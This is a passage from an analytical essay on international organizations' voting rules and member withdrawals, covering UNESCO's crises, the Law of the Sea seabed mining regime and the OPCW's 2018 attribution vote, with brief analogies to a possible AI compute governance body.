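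The evidence on management was stronger. Congress requested GAO's *Improvements Needed In UNESCO's Management, Personnel, Financial, And Budgeting Practices* (1984) after the notice of withdrawal, so the report could not have prompted the notice, but it supported the administration's case. M'Bow personally approved hundreds of contract extensions a year, and 359 promotions in 1983. Filling a professional post took almost a year on average. A UNESCO working group found duplicated activities in 57 of the organization's 186 subprogrammes.

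Some of these failings could have helped M'Bow hold a majority together. Newell accused him of steering money towards countries whose support he wanted. GAO found that M'Bow approved every grant from two funds for projects that member states proposed, and that UNESCO often asked for little proof of how recipients spent the money. One fund also paid more than $166,000 for delegates' travel to the General Conference, without a clear policy on who qualified. GAO did not show that anyone traded a vote for a grant, but M'Bow had the means to reward supporters and the governing bodies were not watching closely.

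It also found, in UNESCO's favour, that external auditors had certified the accounts, that the financial controls were generally reasonable, and that the number of regular staff had stayed about the same for ten years. On this evidence, the United States had good grounds for demanding better management, but its case for leaving depended more on whether UNESCO had become hopelessly political.

### Whether the majority had already given way

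The National Commission thought the United States was leaving just as UNESCO was improving. It reported that negotiations on communication at the 1983 General Conference had generally favoured the Western position on press freedom. Nobody had challenged Israel's credentials there. Edmund Hennelly, the head of the American delegation, ranked the conference among the "least politicized and most constructive" that the United States had attended in recent years. The United States had also joined the consensus on the basic elements of UNESCO's six-year programme.

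The dispute had shown signs of easing a year earlier. At a special session in December 1982, the General Conference adopted a resolution that recognized the media's value in scrutinizing abuses of power. Díez writes that Western press organizations, meeting in Talloires, France, in 1983, welcomed it as recognition of what an independent press could do for individual freedom. Two years before, the same organizations had called on UNESCO to give up any attempt to regulate the press.

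The National Commission also disputed the charge of politicization. By its count, the programmes that the State Department considered highly political took up about 1 percent of the annual budget. Seán MacBride, whose commission had produced the 1980 report on communication, wrote in one of his last texts that the campaign against UNESCO and M'Bow was "reminiscent of McCarthyism".

MacBride's criticism of the press coverage had some basis. An independent press council studied 181 American editorials on UNESCO's communication policy and found that 158 were very hostile. It also criticized newspapers for ignoring UNESCO's work on literacy and historic monuments. In *UNESCO*, a Heritage Foundation paper that urged the government to go through with its decision, Lasater (1984) said that hardly any knowledgeable observer disputed the charges. But the National Commission had disputed most of them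 in print that year.

Newell answered the argument about concessions by saying he suspected that the improvements in 1983 were tactical or temporary. The majority could indeed have reversed them, but the same was true in any organization that votes by majority, including the other UN agencies that he wanted the United States to stay in. The critics were right that the majority had made concessions on the press and Israel, but it had conceded much less on spending, which the United States opposed alone.

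### What UNESCO lost

The American contribution for 1984–85 was $86.2 million, or 25 percent of member states' dues. This was about 14 percent of UNESCO's total budget of $608 million, which also included money from other UN agencies and voluntary donors. Britain had been paying roughly another 5 percent of the dues. Singapore also withdrew in 1985.

The regular budget for 1986–87 fell by 14.3 percent a year, or about 27 percent over two years. This is close to the combined American and British share, so the remaining members seem to have chosen to shrink the organization rather than pay much more themselves. Regular staff fell from 3,316 at the end of 1983 to 2,697 in mid-1991, a drop of 19 percent. The cuts did little to move UNESCO closer to the poorer countries it served, since the share of staff in Paris stayed at about 73 percent.

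Washington had expected the loss of money to force UNESCO to set priorities, but UNESCO spent several years on the smaller budget without much reform. It reduced the number of its separate activities from 2,041 in 1988–89 to 1,354 in 1990–91, after a new Director-General had taken over.

The United States lost its vote but kept some ties to UNESCO. It set up an observer mission in Paris and continued to fund work it valued, contributing about $4 million in 1990–91, mainly for science. Newell had recommended this kind of selective cooperation. For a rich country, it greatly reduced the disadvantages of being outside.

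### A new Director-General and a new policy on the press

M'Bow's second term ended in 1987. Quirós (2017), in *La Unesco, la comunicación y el neoliberalismo*, writes that many Western governments threatened to leave if the executive board nominated M'Bow again, and that M'Bow gave up his candidacy even though he had the votes. Quirós is fiercely critical of the withdrawals, which he compares to Kafka's *The Trial*, so he has reason to stress Western pressure. Still, such a threat would have been credible after two large contributors had left. In November the General Conference elected Federico Mayor, a Spanish biochemist.

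According to GAO, UNESCO had made very little management reform before Mayor's election. Mayor delegated decisions on staff and money, and the executive board began to examine budgets more closely. GAO officials later told Congress that comprehensive reform began only after 1988.

Mayor also changed UNESCO's approach to the media. In November 1989 the General Conference adopted a new communication strategy that supported a free flow of information and a wider, better balanced distribution of news "without any obstacle to freedom of expression". UNESCO still promised developing countries help with training and equipment, but the campaign for a new order was effectively over. Quirós considers this the liquidation of everything members had achieved between 1976 and 1980.

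African journalists soon gave the new policy a stronger basis than Western approval. On 3 May 1991, at a seminar that UNESCO and the UN organized in Namibia, they adopted the Windhoek Declaration, which called for an independent, pluralistic and free press. They wanted newspapers free of government and economic control and opposed monopolies of any kind. The worry about monopolies had also appeared in the Belgrade resolution, but at Windhoek journalists spoke for themselves, often against their own governments. The General Conference endorsed the declaration later that year.

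### The slow returns

The two countries stayed out of UNESCO in the early 1990s, which suggests that the new information order was not the main obstacle. The State Department reviewed UNESCO in 1990 and decided against rejoining, this time because the organization had not reformed its management enough. *Unesco* (Nicholson, 1995), a motion in the British Parliament, noted President Clinton's assurance that a return would be a high priority once the budget allowed.

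British politicians were also growing impatient. Another parliamentary motion, *United Kingdom And Unesco* (Wells, 1990), congratulated Mayor on dealing with politicization, poor management and the dispute over press freedom. Four years later, 203 MPs signed *Unesco* (Rowlands, 1994), a motion calling on Britain to return without waiting for the United States. Britain rejoined on 1 July 1997, two months after Labour came to power.

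The United States rejoined UNESCO on 1 October 2003. GAO's *Status of Reforms and Budgets* (2003) reports that the government cited UNESCO's progress on reform as its reason for returning. But President George W. Bush had announced the return in September 2002, in the speech where he pressed the UN to act against Iraq, and he had reason then to show goodwill towards international organizations. UNESCO's reforms made a return possible, but domestic politics and diplomacy seem to have determined its timing.

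### Whether leaving disciplined the majority

By 1991 UNESCO had a smaller budget, a new leader and a press policy that Western governments liked. Supporters of the withdrawals could reasonably say that leaving had worked. Their case is strongest on the budget, because the remaining members had to cut spending or replace the lost contributions. It is weaker on press policy, because the countries that had backed the new information order were changing for other reasons.

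One was the debt crisis that began in August 1982, when Mexico announced that it could no longer service its foreign loans. Many other developing countries soon needed help from the IMF and Western banks, which left them with less leverage to demand a new economic order or the information order they had linked to it. The timing fits the milder conferences of 1982 and 1983, which both came before the American notice. But debt did not stop members from adopting a larger budget in 1983, and it does not explain why the main change at UNESCO came four years later.

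Soviet reform fits the later dates better. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and began to relax censorship at home. By the time members adopted the 1989 strategy, the Soviet government was no longer pressing for government control of the media's work across borders, and communist rule was collapsing in Eastern Europe. The Non-Aligned countries had most of the votes and could have continued without Soviet support, but they would have lost a powerful sponsor.

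The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the war between Iran and Iraq from 1980 also divided the Non-Aligned Movement, but they did not immediately weaken support for the new order. Díez reports that Non-Aligned governments meeting in Guyana in May 1981 declared their "complete support" for UNESCO's work on it. The divisions mattered more in the 1987 election, when Pakistan, a member of the movement, nominated its foreign minister to run against M'Bow.

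The order of events suggests that threats to leave had more influence than absence. UNESCO made its first concessions on management in 1984, when the United States was still a member and might have changed its mind. It made few further reforms from 1985 to 1987, when the loss was most recent. Change came after other Western members had reportedly threatened to leave too.

Kroeger had recorded this disagreement in advance. Owen Harries, a former Australian ambassador to UNESCO who had moved to the Heritage Foundation, said it was best to keep up pressure from outside. Mourik predicted that reforms would stall without the Americans, and for three years he was largely right. State Department officials had hoped to repeat their experience at the International Labour Organization (ILO), which the United States left in 1977 and rejoined about two years later. Sussman thought the comparison misleading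 because American labour unions strongly influenced policy towards the ILO, whereas no single group had a similar interest in UNESCO.

The withdrawals probably hastened the end of the new information order, but it might have ended anyway because Soviet support collapsed and indebted governments were weak. Had the two countries stayed, the budget would almost certainly have been larger and M'Bow would have had a better chance of a third term. Because they left, they also had no vote for years after UNESCO had met many of their original demands. Russia, by contrast, stayed in the OPCW after losing the 2018 vote.

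### The vote on Palestine

On 31 October 2011 the General Conference admitted Palestine as a member by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. Admission required a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions, and the yes votes came to 88 percent. If every abstaining state had voted no, the share would have been 62 percent and the proposal would have failed. Many of those states were American allies that did not want to support Palestine's admission or vote against it.

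The United States stopped paying its dues, which then made up 22 percent of the total. President Obama had no choice, because laws Congress had passed in 1990 and 1994 prohibited funding for any UN agency that admitted Palestine as a full member. After two years without paying, the United States lost its vote in the General Conference under the ordinary rule on arrears.

This case is hard to reconcile with the view that the threat of losing money restrains a majority. Members knew about the laws before the vote and still admitted Palestine. In the 1970s the suspension of funds helped get Israel back into its regional group, but at that time Congress could resume payments once members had compromised. In 2011 the laws left American diplomats no compromise to offer. To keep the money, members would have had to reject Palestine outright, and most of them cared more about its admission than about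 the American contribution.

The vote does not fit the definition of capture very well either. The General Conference has the power to admit members, and the majority followed the procedure in the constitution. Opponents could still argue that members had used UNESCO to settle a question of statehood that belonged in negotiations with Israel. Supporters saw the vote as a way to stop one powerful state from deciding who could join an organization of equals.

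### The third American exit

President Trump's first administration gave notice of withdrawal in October 2017, citing the unpaid dues, the need for reform and bias against Israel. The United States left at the end of 2018. Africanews' *US leaves UNESCO again* (2025) reports that it returned in July 2023, after President Biden's administration applied to rejoin. By then Congress had allowed payments to resume.

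Trump's second administration announced another withdrawal on 22 July 2025. State Department spokeswoman Tammy Bruce said in a statement that UNESCO advanced "divisive social and cultural causes" and that membership was not in the national interest (Michigan Public, 2025). The administration also repeated the charge of bias against Israel. Audrey Azoulay, then the Director-General, said she deeply regretted the decision (UN News, *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency*, 2025).

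UNESCO depended less on American money this time. The United States provided about 8 percent of its total budget in 2025, compared with 14 percent from American dues in 1984–85. Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* focuses more on the harm to Americans, who will have less say in international work on education, science and culture. Experts cited in Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025) expect China to gain influence across the UN system.

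UNESCO's own conduct also explains less of this exit than it did of the one announced in 1983. Shultz assured the UN then that the United States was not planning a wider retreat, but in January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organizations, and in September the United States also gave notice to a European anti-corruption body. 凤凰网's *美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026), a Chinese news report on the September notice, still listed UNESCO among the organizations Washington had announced it would leave. As of early December 2026, the United States is still a full member of UNESCO, and its withdrawal is due to take effect on 31 December.

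## The seabed mining treaty and its revision for the industrial powers

While governments argued over news at UNESCO, a UN conference was writing a treaty for the oceans. Part of the treaty dealt with polymetallic nodules, metal-rich lumps on the deep seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. Only a few industrial states had the money and technology to mine them, but every state had one vote on the rules.

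An AI compute body would start from a similar imbalance, because a handful of states make the advanced chips or host most of the large data centres. The comparison is imperfect because chips have owners and sit on national territory, whereas nobody owned the deep seabed, which delegates declared the common heritage of mankind. Seabed mining was also unprofitable in 1982, so governments could argue about it for years without giving up much.

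### The vote of April 1982

President Nixon proposed an oceans treaty in 1970, and negotiations began three years later. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2007), they arose because naval powers such as the United States wanted to stop coastal states from claiming more and more of the ocean, and developing countries wanted guaranteed access to resources far from shore. The industrial countries accepted most of the resulting Law of the Sea Convention but objected to Part XI, which covered seabed mining.

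Part XI created the International Seabed Authority, which would license mining and run its own mining company, the Enterprise. Member states had to help finance the Enterprise's first mine, and private miners had to share technology. The Authority could also limit production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

In January 1982 Reagan announced six objectives for changing the draft treaty. One was to give participating states a decision-making role that reflected their "political and economic interests and financial contributions." He also opposed any compulsory transfer of private technology.

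The conference tried for consensus until its last day, 30 April. That morning Peru's delegate spoke for the Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating group. He said the group would accept some late proposals that went further than it liked, but only if the conference adopted the treaty without a vote. The conference president, Tommy Koh of Singapore, then read out a letter in which the head of the American delegation requested a recorded vote. The United Nations' *181st Plenary meeting* (1982) also records a last Canadian appeal for a compromise that 11 countries had drafted. The American delegate said it deserved careful consideration, and Koh replied that he wished the Americans had thought so a few weeks earlier.

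The Group of 77 knew it could win a vote but offered concessions to avoid one, presumably because a mining treaty would be worth much less if the states able to mine the seabed did not join.

The conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Report on the Participation by the IOC Representative in the Eleventh Session* (1982) lists Israel, Turkey, the United States and Venezuela as voting no. Thailand, nine Soviet-bloc delegations and seven West European countries, including Britain and West Germany, abstained. Even if all 17 had voted no, 86 percent of the votes would have been in favor.

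The vote did not simply divide poor countries from rich ones. France and Japan, which could both have mined the seabed, voted yes. According to JTA's *Israel and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea*, Israel voted no because the treaty gave standing to the Palestine Liberation Organization, not because of the mining rules.

### The American objections

Reagan refused to sign the treaty. In a statement on 9 July (Reagan Library 1982), he said the decision-making process would not give the United States a role that protected its interests. He objected that amendments could bind the country without its approval, that private companies would have to hand over technology, and that future miners had no assured access. He also thought the rules would deter mining altogether.

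Reagan added that the states voting no or abstaining produced more than 60 percent of the world's gross national product. The figure illustrates how little economic weight counts under one-state-one-vote, but it included the Soviet Union and its allies, whose governments did not share his preference for private mining.

Doug Bandow, a former deputy US representative to the conference, went further and called the treaty an "avaricious grab for the resources, money and technology" of industrial countries (Bandow 1982). His charge describes exploitation of the outvoted states better than capture, since the Authority did not yet exist and had no mandate for anyone to exceed. The Group of 77 feared the opposite outcome and warned, in a resolution accompanying the treaty, that the gap in marine technology between rich and poor countries would widen without urgent action.

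Multinational Monitor's *Law of the Sea "No" From U.S. Burns U.N* (1982) reports that the U.S. vote against the treaty disturbed some American mining companies. A company about to spend heavily on a mine site needs other countries to recognize its claim, and a national licence alone might not secure that recognition.

But the United States lost little by staying out at the time. Reagan conceded that demand did not yet justify mining the seabed, and in 1983 he announced that the country would follow the Convention's rules on navigation and overflight anyway. In terms of Daßler et al.'s model, *θ* was small because the United States expected to get most of what it valued in the treaty without joining.

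### A treaty without miners

In December 1982 the majority in the UN General Assembly voted to use the UN's regular budget, to which the United States was the largest contributor, to fund a commission that would prepare the Authority's work. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations* records 134 votes for the resolution and 2 against, with 8 abstentions. An American and Turkish amendment lost by 134 to 3. Reagan (1982) withheld the American share, arguing in *Statement on the Withholding of United States Funds* that the commission was legally independent of the UN and so was not a proper UN expense.

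The Convention was to take effect one year after its 60th ratification. By July 1994 it had 61 ratifications, all but one from developing countries, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994). These states could bring the Authority into existence but could not supply the money for the Enterprise's first mine. Few of them had companies that might apply for a licence or technology that the Enterprise could use. Industrial states outside the treaty could meanwhile license their own companies, as the United States had prepared to do with the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980.

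UNESCO could keep running school programmes and protecting monuments without the United States, which paid a quarter of its dues, but a seabed authority without the industrial states would have had almost nothing to regulate.

The UN Secretary-General held informal talks from 1990 to 1994 to solve this problem. On 28 July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an agreement that rewrote Part XI. Its stated aim was "universal participation". The table summarizes the main changes apart from voting, based on the text in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994).

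| Subject | 1982 treaty | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | Member states finance its first mine | No state has to pay; it begins with joint ventures |
| Technology | Private miners must transfer it | The Enterprise and developing states buy it on commercial terms; the Authority may ask miners to help |
| Production | The Authority can limit it | Commercial principles and trade rules apply, including limits on subsidies |
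| Countries that mine the same metals on land | Production limits protect them | A fund can compensate developing countries for serious losses |

The industrial states won nearly every point Reagan had raised about money and technology. Developing countries kept the principle of common heritage, the Authority and the prospect of a share in future revenue. Negotiators made sure that developing countries could not bring the revision into force by themselves. It needed the consent of 40 states, including at least seven from a list of early seabed investors, and at least five of those seven had to be developed countries.

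The preamble cites "political and economic changes, including market-oriented approaches", and the end of Soviet communism had certainly made state-run mining less attractive. The losing side's refusal to take part probably also led the majority, which had won the vote by 130 to 4, to give up much of what it had gained.

### How the Seabed Authority votes

Every member has one vote in the Assembly, and 36 members sit on the Council, which issues rules and licences. Both bodies seek consensus first. The Council can postpone a decision if it thinks further negotiation might help.

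If consensus fails, a simple majority decides questions of procedure. Decisions on substance need a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, and in the Council any one of four chambers can also block such a decision.

| Chamber | Council seats | No votes needed to stop a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Large consumers or importers of the minerals | 4 | 3 |
| States with the largest investments in seabed mining | 4 | 3 |
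| Major exporters of the same minerals | 4 | 3 |
| Developing states among the other members | Varies within the remaining 24 | More than half of the chamber |

Suppose all 36 members vote and the proposal wins by 33 to 3. It easily meets the two-thirds requirement, since blocking it under that rule would take 13 no votes. But it still fails if the three opponents are all large investors. The developing states can block proposals in the same way, so the rich states cannot use their chambers to push through rules of their own.

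One of the four consumer seats is reserved for the state that had the largest economy when the Convention took effect in November 1994, if that state wants it. The provision names no country, but it could only mean the United States. Because the date is fixed, the United States would keep its claim to the seat even if another economy overtook it. The seat carries no veto in ordinary votes, so the United States would need two of the other three consumers on its side to block a decision.

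The United States would have more power over decisions that require consensus, including those on sharing mining revenue and amending the seabed rules, because a single Council member can block them. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee concluded that no decision could place a substantive new obligation on the United States without its consent. But the committee wanted the government to state this interpretation formally on joining, so it may not have thought the text fully guaranteed that protection.

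The Assembly and the Council must base any decision with budgetary implications on the recommendations of a 15-member Finance Committee. The committee decides matters of substance by consensus, and the five largest contributors each have a seat as long as the Authority depends on members' dues. This largely meets Kirkpatrick's complaint that the states paying UNESCO's bills did not have the votes. The Assembly must also act on the Council's recommendation when it decides financial matters or any subject over which the two share authority. It can send a recommendation back to the Council but cannot write its own.

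Applications to mine or explore follow a different procedure, which favours the applicant. A Legal and Technical Commission examines each plan of work and decides by simple majority whether to recommend it. If the Commission recommends a plan, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of those voting, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. If the Council makes no decision, the plan normally counts as approved after 60 days.

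Two friendly states in a four-member chamber can therefore save an application that the other 34 members oppose, since a 2–2 tie in the chamber is not a majority for rejection. A few industrial states could not block the large majority in the 1982 vote, but under these rules a few of them can secure a licence, provided the Commission supports it. A compute body could copy the chambers, but the presumption in favour of approval matters at least as much to an applicant.

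### Why the United States did not join

The United States signed the 1994 Agreement on 29 July, a day after its adoption. President Clinton sent it to the Senate with the Convention that October. Under the US Constitution, two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, so 34 can block it when all 100 vote.

The Foreign Relations Committee did not hold hearings until 2003. It supported the treaty by 19 votes to 0 in February 2004, but the full Senate took no action. In 2007 President George W. Bush urged senators to approve the treaty, and the committee supported it again, by 17 votes to 4. The Washington Times (2007) reported that Republican leaders responded by seeking 34 signatures on a letter of opposition, hoping to put off a vote.

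Opponents reached that number in July 2012, while Senator John Kerry was trying to revive the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Is All Hope LOST for the Law of the Sea Treaty?* counts 31 Republicans who signed a joint letter, one who wrote separately, and two, Rob Portman and Kelly Ayotte, who wrote together. The full Senate has never voted on the treaty.

The Authority's voting rules may partly explain why the United States opposed the treaty in 1982, when Reagan wanted influence to reflect financial contributions, but they don't explain why it remained outside after 1994. The American government accepted chambers instead of weighted votes and signed at once, and the Clinton and Bush administrations both asked the Senate to approve the result. Many people still blame the voting rules, including Forethought, which writes that the United States wanted weighted voting and refused to join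 without it, although its survey also hedges that this is how matters "sound".

The senators who stopped the treaty gave other reasons. In *Letter to Harry Reid, Majority Leader of the United States Senate*, Kyl, Inhofe and colleagues objected to a loss of sovereignty, compulsory dispute settlement, environmental regulation and the redistribution of wealth to poorer countries, but did not mention weighted voting. According to The Washington Times (2012), Portman and Ayotte wrote that the treaty's terms reached well beyond its good intentions. Many opponents also disliked the royalties that American companies would pay on oil and gas from the outer continental shelf.

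Some of these objections are still about control. When Senator Pat Toomey signed the letter, his office called the Authority unaccountable, which is a complaint about who would spend the royalties. More votes for the United States might have eased that worry, but they would not have removed the royalties or the compulsory tribunals.

Even in 1982, the mining rules may not have been the deciding reason for Reagan's refusal to sign the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* quotes his diary entry of 29 June 1982, which says he had decided not to sign "even without seabed mining provisions". In his public statement ten days later, he criticized only those provisions. The diary is better evidence of what he intended, though not of what his successors would have accepted.

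The 1994 changes persuaded most other industrial countries to join the Convention. By October 2007 the Convention had 155 parties, including every NATO member except Turkey and the United States. The changes could not guarantee the two-thirds Senate majority that the United States needed to join.

### American licences outside the Authority

The Authority has issued contracts for exploration but has been slow to agree on rules for commercial mining. Under the 1994 Agreement, a state whose company plans to mine can request that the Authority finish those rules within two years. Nauru did this in 2021 for a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, but the deadline passed in 2023 with the rules unfinished.

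In April 2025 President Trump ordered the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to speed up licences for mining in international waters under the 1980 law. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied within days. The United States holds that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas and that a state outside the Convention does not need the Authority's permission. *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed* (James, 2026), an opinion article, describes the policy as a way for companies to bypass UN protections.

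China and other members protested, and the Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, said that no state could lawfully mine the international seabed on its own. In July 2025 the Council asked the Legal and Technical Commission to examine whether companies with contracts from the Authority were meeting their obligations. The inquiry put some pressure on The Metals Company, which then held such contracts through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsored, but much less on the United States, which had no contract or membership to lose. The Authority also has no equivalent of a hardware lock to stop a mining ship from working.

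Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026) reports that in June 2026 NOAA found a second company's application for the Pacific seabed in "substantial compliance" with the law. NOAA later certified The Metals Company's exploration application, the first certification under the 1980 law since Trump took office. On 30 September, the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) announced a suit against that decision. The plaintiffs argue that NOAA failed to release documents for public review, so the case concerns American procedure rather than the Authority's rights.

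In November the government also awarded its first seabed exploration leases in American federal waters (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026). These do not challenge the Authority, because the Convention leaves such waters to the coastal state. Granting The Metals Company a licence and recovery permit in international waters would challenge it directly. The company expects NOAA to decide by mid-December 2026 (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

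## The 2018 vote giving the chemical weapons watchdog power to assign blame

The United States, which had lost to majorities made up largely of poorer states at UNESCO and in the seabed negotiations, was on the winning side at the OPCW in June 2018. With Britain and France, it led a majority that outvoted Russia and China, the other two states with a veto in the UN Security Council. The dispute was over attribution, an official finding of who used a chemical weapon, not just whether one was used. Seven months earlier, Russia had used its veto to end that work in the Security Council, and the majority now moved it to the OPCW, where no state has a veto.

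### What the OPCW could do before 2018

Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Western states had threatened military strikes, and Russia brokered the agreement. Other states then removed and destroyed about 1,300 tons of chemical agents, according to Meier's *Chemical Weapons Attacks* (2018). The attacks continued, and in 2014 the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) set up a Fact-Finding Mission to investigate them.

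The mission's inspectors could report that someone had attacked a town with sarin or chlorine, but not who had done it. According to Al-Bab, a website on Middle Eastern affairs, UN investigators worked under the same limit in the 1980s.

The Security Council filled the gap in August 2015 by creating a Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the UN and the OPCW ran. Russia did not use its veto. The Council required all parties in Syria to give the investigators access to places, people and materials, and in November 2016 it renewed their mandate for a year. The joint body found Syrian government forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the use of sarin at Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. It also attributed two mustard gas attacks to the Islamic State.

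Russia, Syria and Iran called these reports biased. Russia first vetoed an extension of the body's mandate on 24 October 2017, two days before the report blaming Syria for the Khan Shaykhun attack came out. It vetoed another extension in November, and the mandate lapsed. The usual account is that Russia shut the body down because of the Khan Shaykhun finding. The first veto was not a reaction to the published report, though Russia may well have guessed its conclusion.

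Moscow also proposed replacements, including a body that could work outside Syria, but Western governments did not support them. Fernando Arias, who became the OPCW's Director-General in July 2018, recalled in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) that the joint body left several important cases uninvestigated. The Fact-Finding Mission continued to confirm attacks, but nobody had the authority to say who was responsible for them.

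### Salisbury

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia fell ill from a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain asked the OPCW for technical help. Inspectors took samples, and the laboratory results supported Britain's identification of the poison as a novichok, one of a family of military nerve agents. According to *Strengthening Global Regimes* (Anthony 2020), the laboratories found almost no impurities in it. The British government said Russian state responsibility was the only plausible explanation. Russia denied involvement, but Western states expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats.

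The OPCW's report on Salisbury covered only the chemical, so Britain had independent confirmation of the weapon but had to rely on its own investigation and its allies' agreement to name the culprit. *Russia Envoy*, a Reuters report in The Moscow Times, cites the poisoning as one reason Britain campaigned to strengthen the OPCW.

A few days before the session, the UK government (2018) denied that it was asking anyone to take sides "in some global confrontation". It argued that the attack in Salisbury could have happened anywhere, as could the 2017 attack at Kuala Lumpur airport, in which the half-brother of North Korea's leader was killed with the nerve agent VX. Many governments with no stake in Syria could agree with that. But Britain was accusing Russia of one chemical attack and of shielding the perpetrator of several others, so Russia had some reason to see the proposal as aimed at it.

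### Who called the session

Sanders-Zakre (2018), in *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*, traces the idea to a meeting in Paris on 18 May, where a French-led coalition of 34 countries called for a special session of the OPCW's members. Eleven states formally requested the session on 29 May: Australia, Bulgaria, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Poland, Romania, Britain and the United States. The request needed support from a third of the members, or 65 states, and 65 supported it.

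China, Iran, Russia, Syria and Venezuela told the OPCW's Executive Council that they doubted the sponsors' commitment to the Convention. India objected more mildly that waiting for the annual conference in November, and the five-yearly review of the Convention after it, would leave more time to study proposals and build a consensus. The sponsors answered that the recent attacks were an "unprecedented threat". Their hurry is understandable, since the Fact-Finding Mission was about to report on an attack in Douma that April, but it left governments only 13 days between receiving the first British draft and the meeting. Britain revised the draft substantially after consulting other states and circulated a new version on 22 June.

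### Seven votes in two days

Delegations from 152 of the 193 members met in The Hague on 26 June. The Convention requires members to try for consensus before voting, but Orakhelashvili could find no record that they had done so (*The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*, 2020). When he asked, the OPCW's press office replied only that members had followed all rules and procedures. Russia's position made consensus very unlikely anyway.

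Members first disputed the agenda, which had one substantive item, "Upholding the global ban against chemical weapons use". Members then voted on five amendments to the British draft. OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records how each state voted.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 98 | 9 |
| Kazakhstan's amendment | 22 | 76 |
| Belarus's amendment | 23 | 78 |
| Venezuela's amendment | 21 | 78 |
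| Iran's amendment | 19 | 79 |
| Burundi's amendment | 23 | 78 |
| The British draft decision | 82 | 24 |

Britain and France spoke against every amendment, and none came close to passing. Russia and China had submitted a rival draft but withdrew it in favour of one from Burundi, supported by Belarus, Iran, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Venezuela. Burundi withdrew its draft after the British one passed.

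The roll calls show more movement between the two votes than the totals do. Nineteen states that voted for the agenda did not vote for the decision. Five of them (Belarus, Botswana, Kazakhstan, Uganda and Uzbekistan) voted against it, and the other 14, including Argentina, Indonesia and Iraq, abstained or did not vote. Ghana, Guyana and the Seychelles voted for the decision but had not voted for the agenda. So there was wide agreement that the members should discuss the subject, but less that the OPCW should assign blame.

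### Who voted no

Twenty-three other states voted with Russia against the decision. They included Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Iran and Syria. China, India, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar, the Philippines and Vietnam also voted against it, as did three Latin American states (Bolivia, Nicaragua and Venezuela) and seven African states (South Africa, Botswana, Burundi, Eritrea, Namibia, Sudan and Uganda).

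India's record is the best evidence that these states were not a single bloc. It voted against all five amendments, siding each time with Britain and the United States, and then voted against the decision. *Explanation of Vote by India on the Draft Decision by UK* (2018), from the Embassy of India in the Netherlands, praises the Convention as "multilaterally negotiated" and "universally accepted". This praise and India's wish to wait for November suggest that its opposition came more from concern about how members were changing the OPCW than from any sympathy for Syria. South Africa, by contrast, supported all five amendments before voting against the decision.

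Three critics of the British draft, Algeria, Azerbaijan and Cuba, did not vote against it in the end. All three had voted for every amendment, and Cuba had opposed even the agenda.

The majority extended beyond the Western alliance to Nigeria, Ghana and Malawi, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states, much of Latin America, and Pacific countries such as Tonga and Vanuatu. Each state had one vote, so the Cook Islands' vote offset China's. The rule helped a coalition led by rich and well-armed states, because Britain and France won over more governments than Russia did. One-state-one-vote therefore does not always favour the weak against the strong.

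### The arithmetic

The official report gives only the yes and no votes, but McLeish's chapter *Chemical weapons*, in the yearbook of the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, reports that 26 states abstained. The membership therefore divided as follows.

| | States |
|---|---|
| Voted yes | 82 |
| Voted no | 24 |
| Abstained | 26 |
| Attended but took no part in the vote | 20 |
| Did not attend | 41 |
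| **All members** | **193** |

Some of the 20 may have lost their votes, because the Convention takes the vote from members that owe two full years of dues.

The proposal received 82 of the 106 yes and no votes, 11 more than the 71 it needed for a two-thirds majority. Reuters called this easily enough. The proposal was safe against defections, since 12 states would have had to switch from yes to no to defeat it. It was less safe against the 26 abstaining states, because if 18 of them had voted no, the opponents would have had 42 votes, enough to block it. It would also have failed if abstentions had counted toward the total, since it would then have needed 88 votes.

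| Rule | Yes votes needed | Result with 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the yes and no votes (the Convention's rule) | 71 of 106 | Passes |
| Two-thirds of all votes, counting abstentions | 88 of 132 | Fails by 6 |
| Majority of all members | 97 of 193 | Fails by 15 |
| Two-thirds of all members | 129 of 193 | Fails by 47 |

Russia later argued that 111 of the 193 members had not supported the decision. That figure is correct, but 41 of the 111 were absent from the vote, and Russia had accepted the voting rule when it joined. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the sponsors, who would have lobbied the absent and undecided states harder if they had needed their votes.

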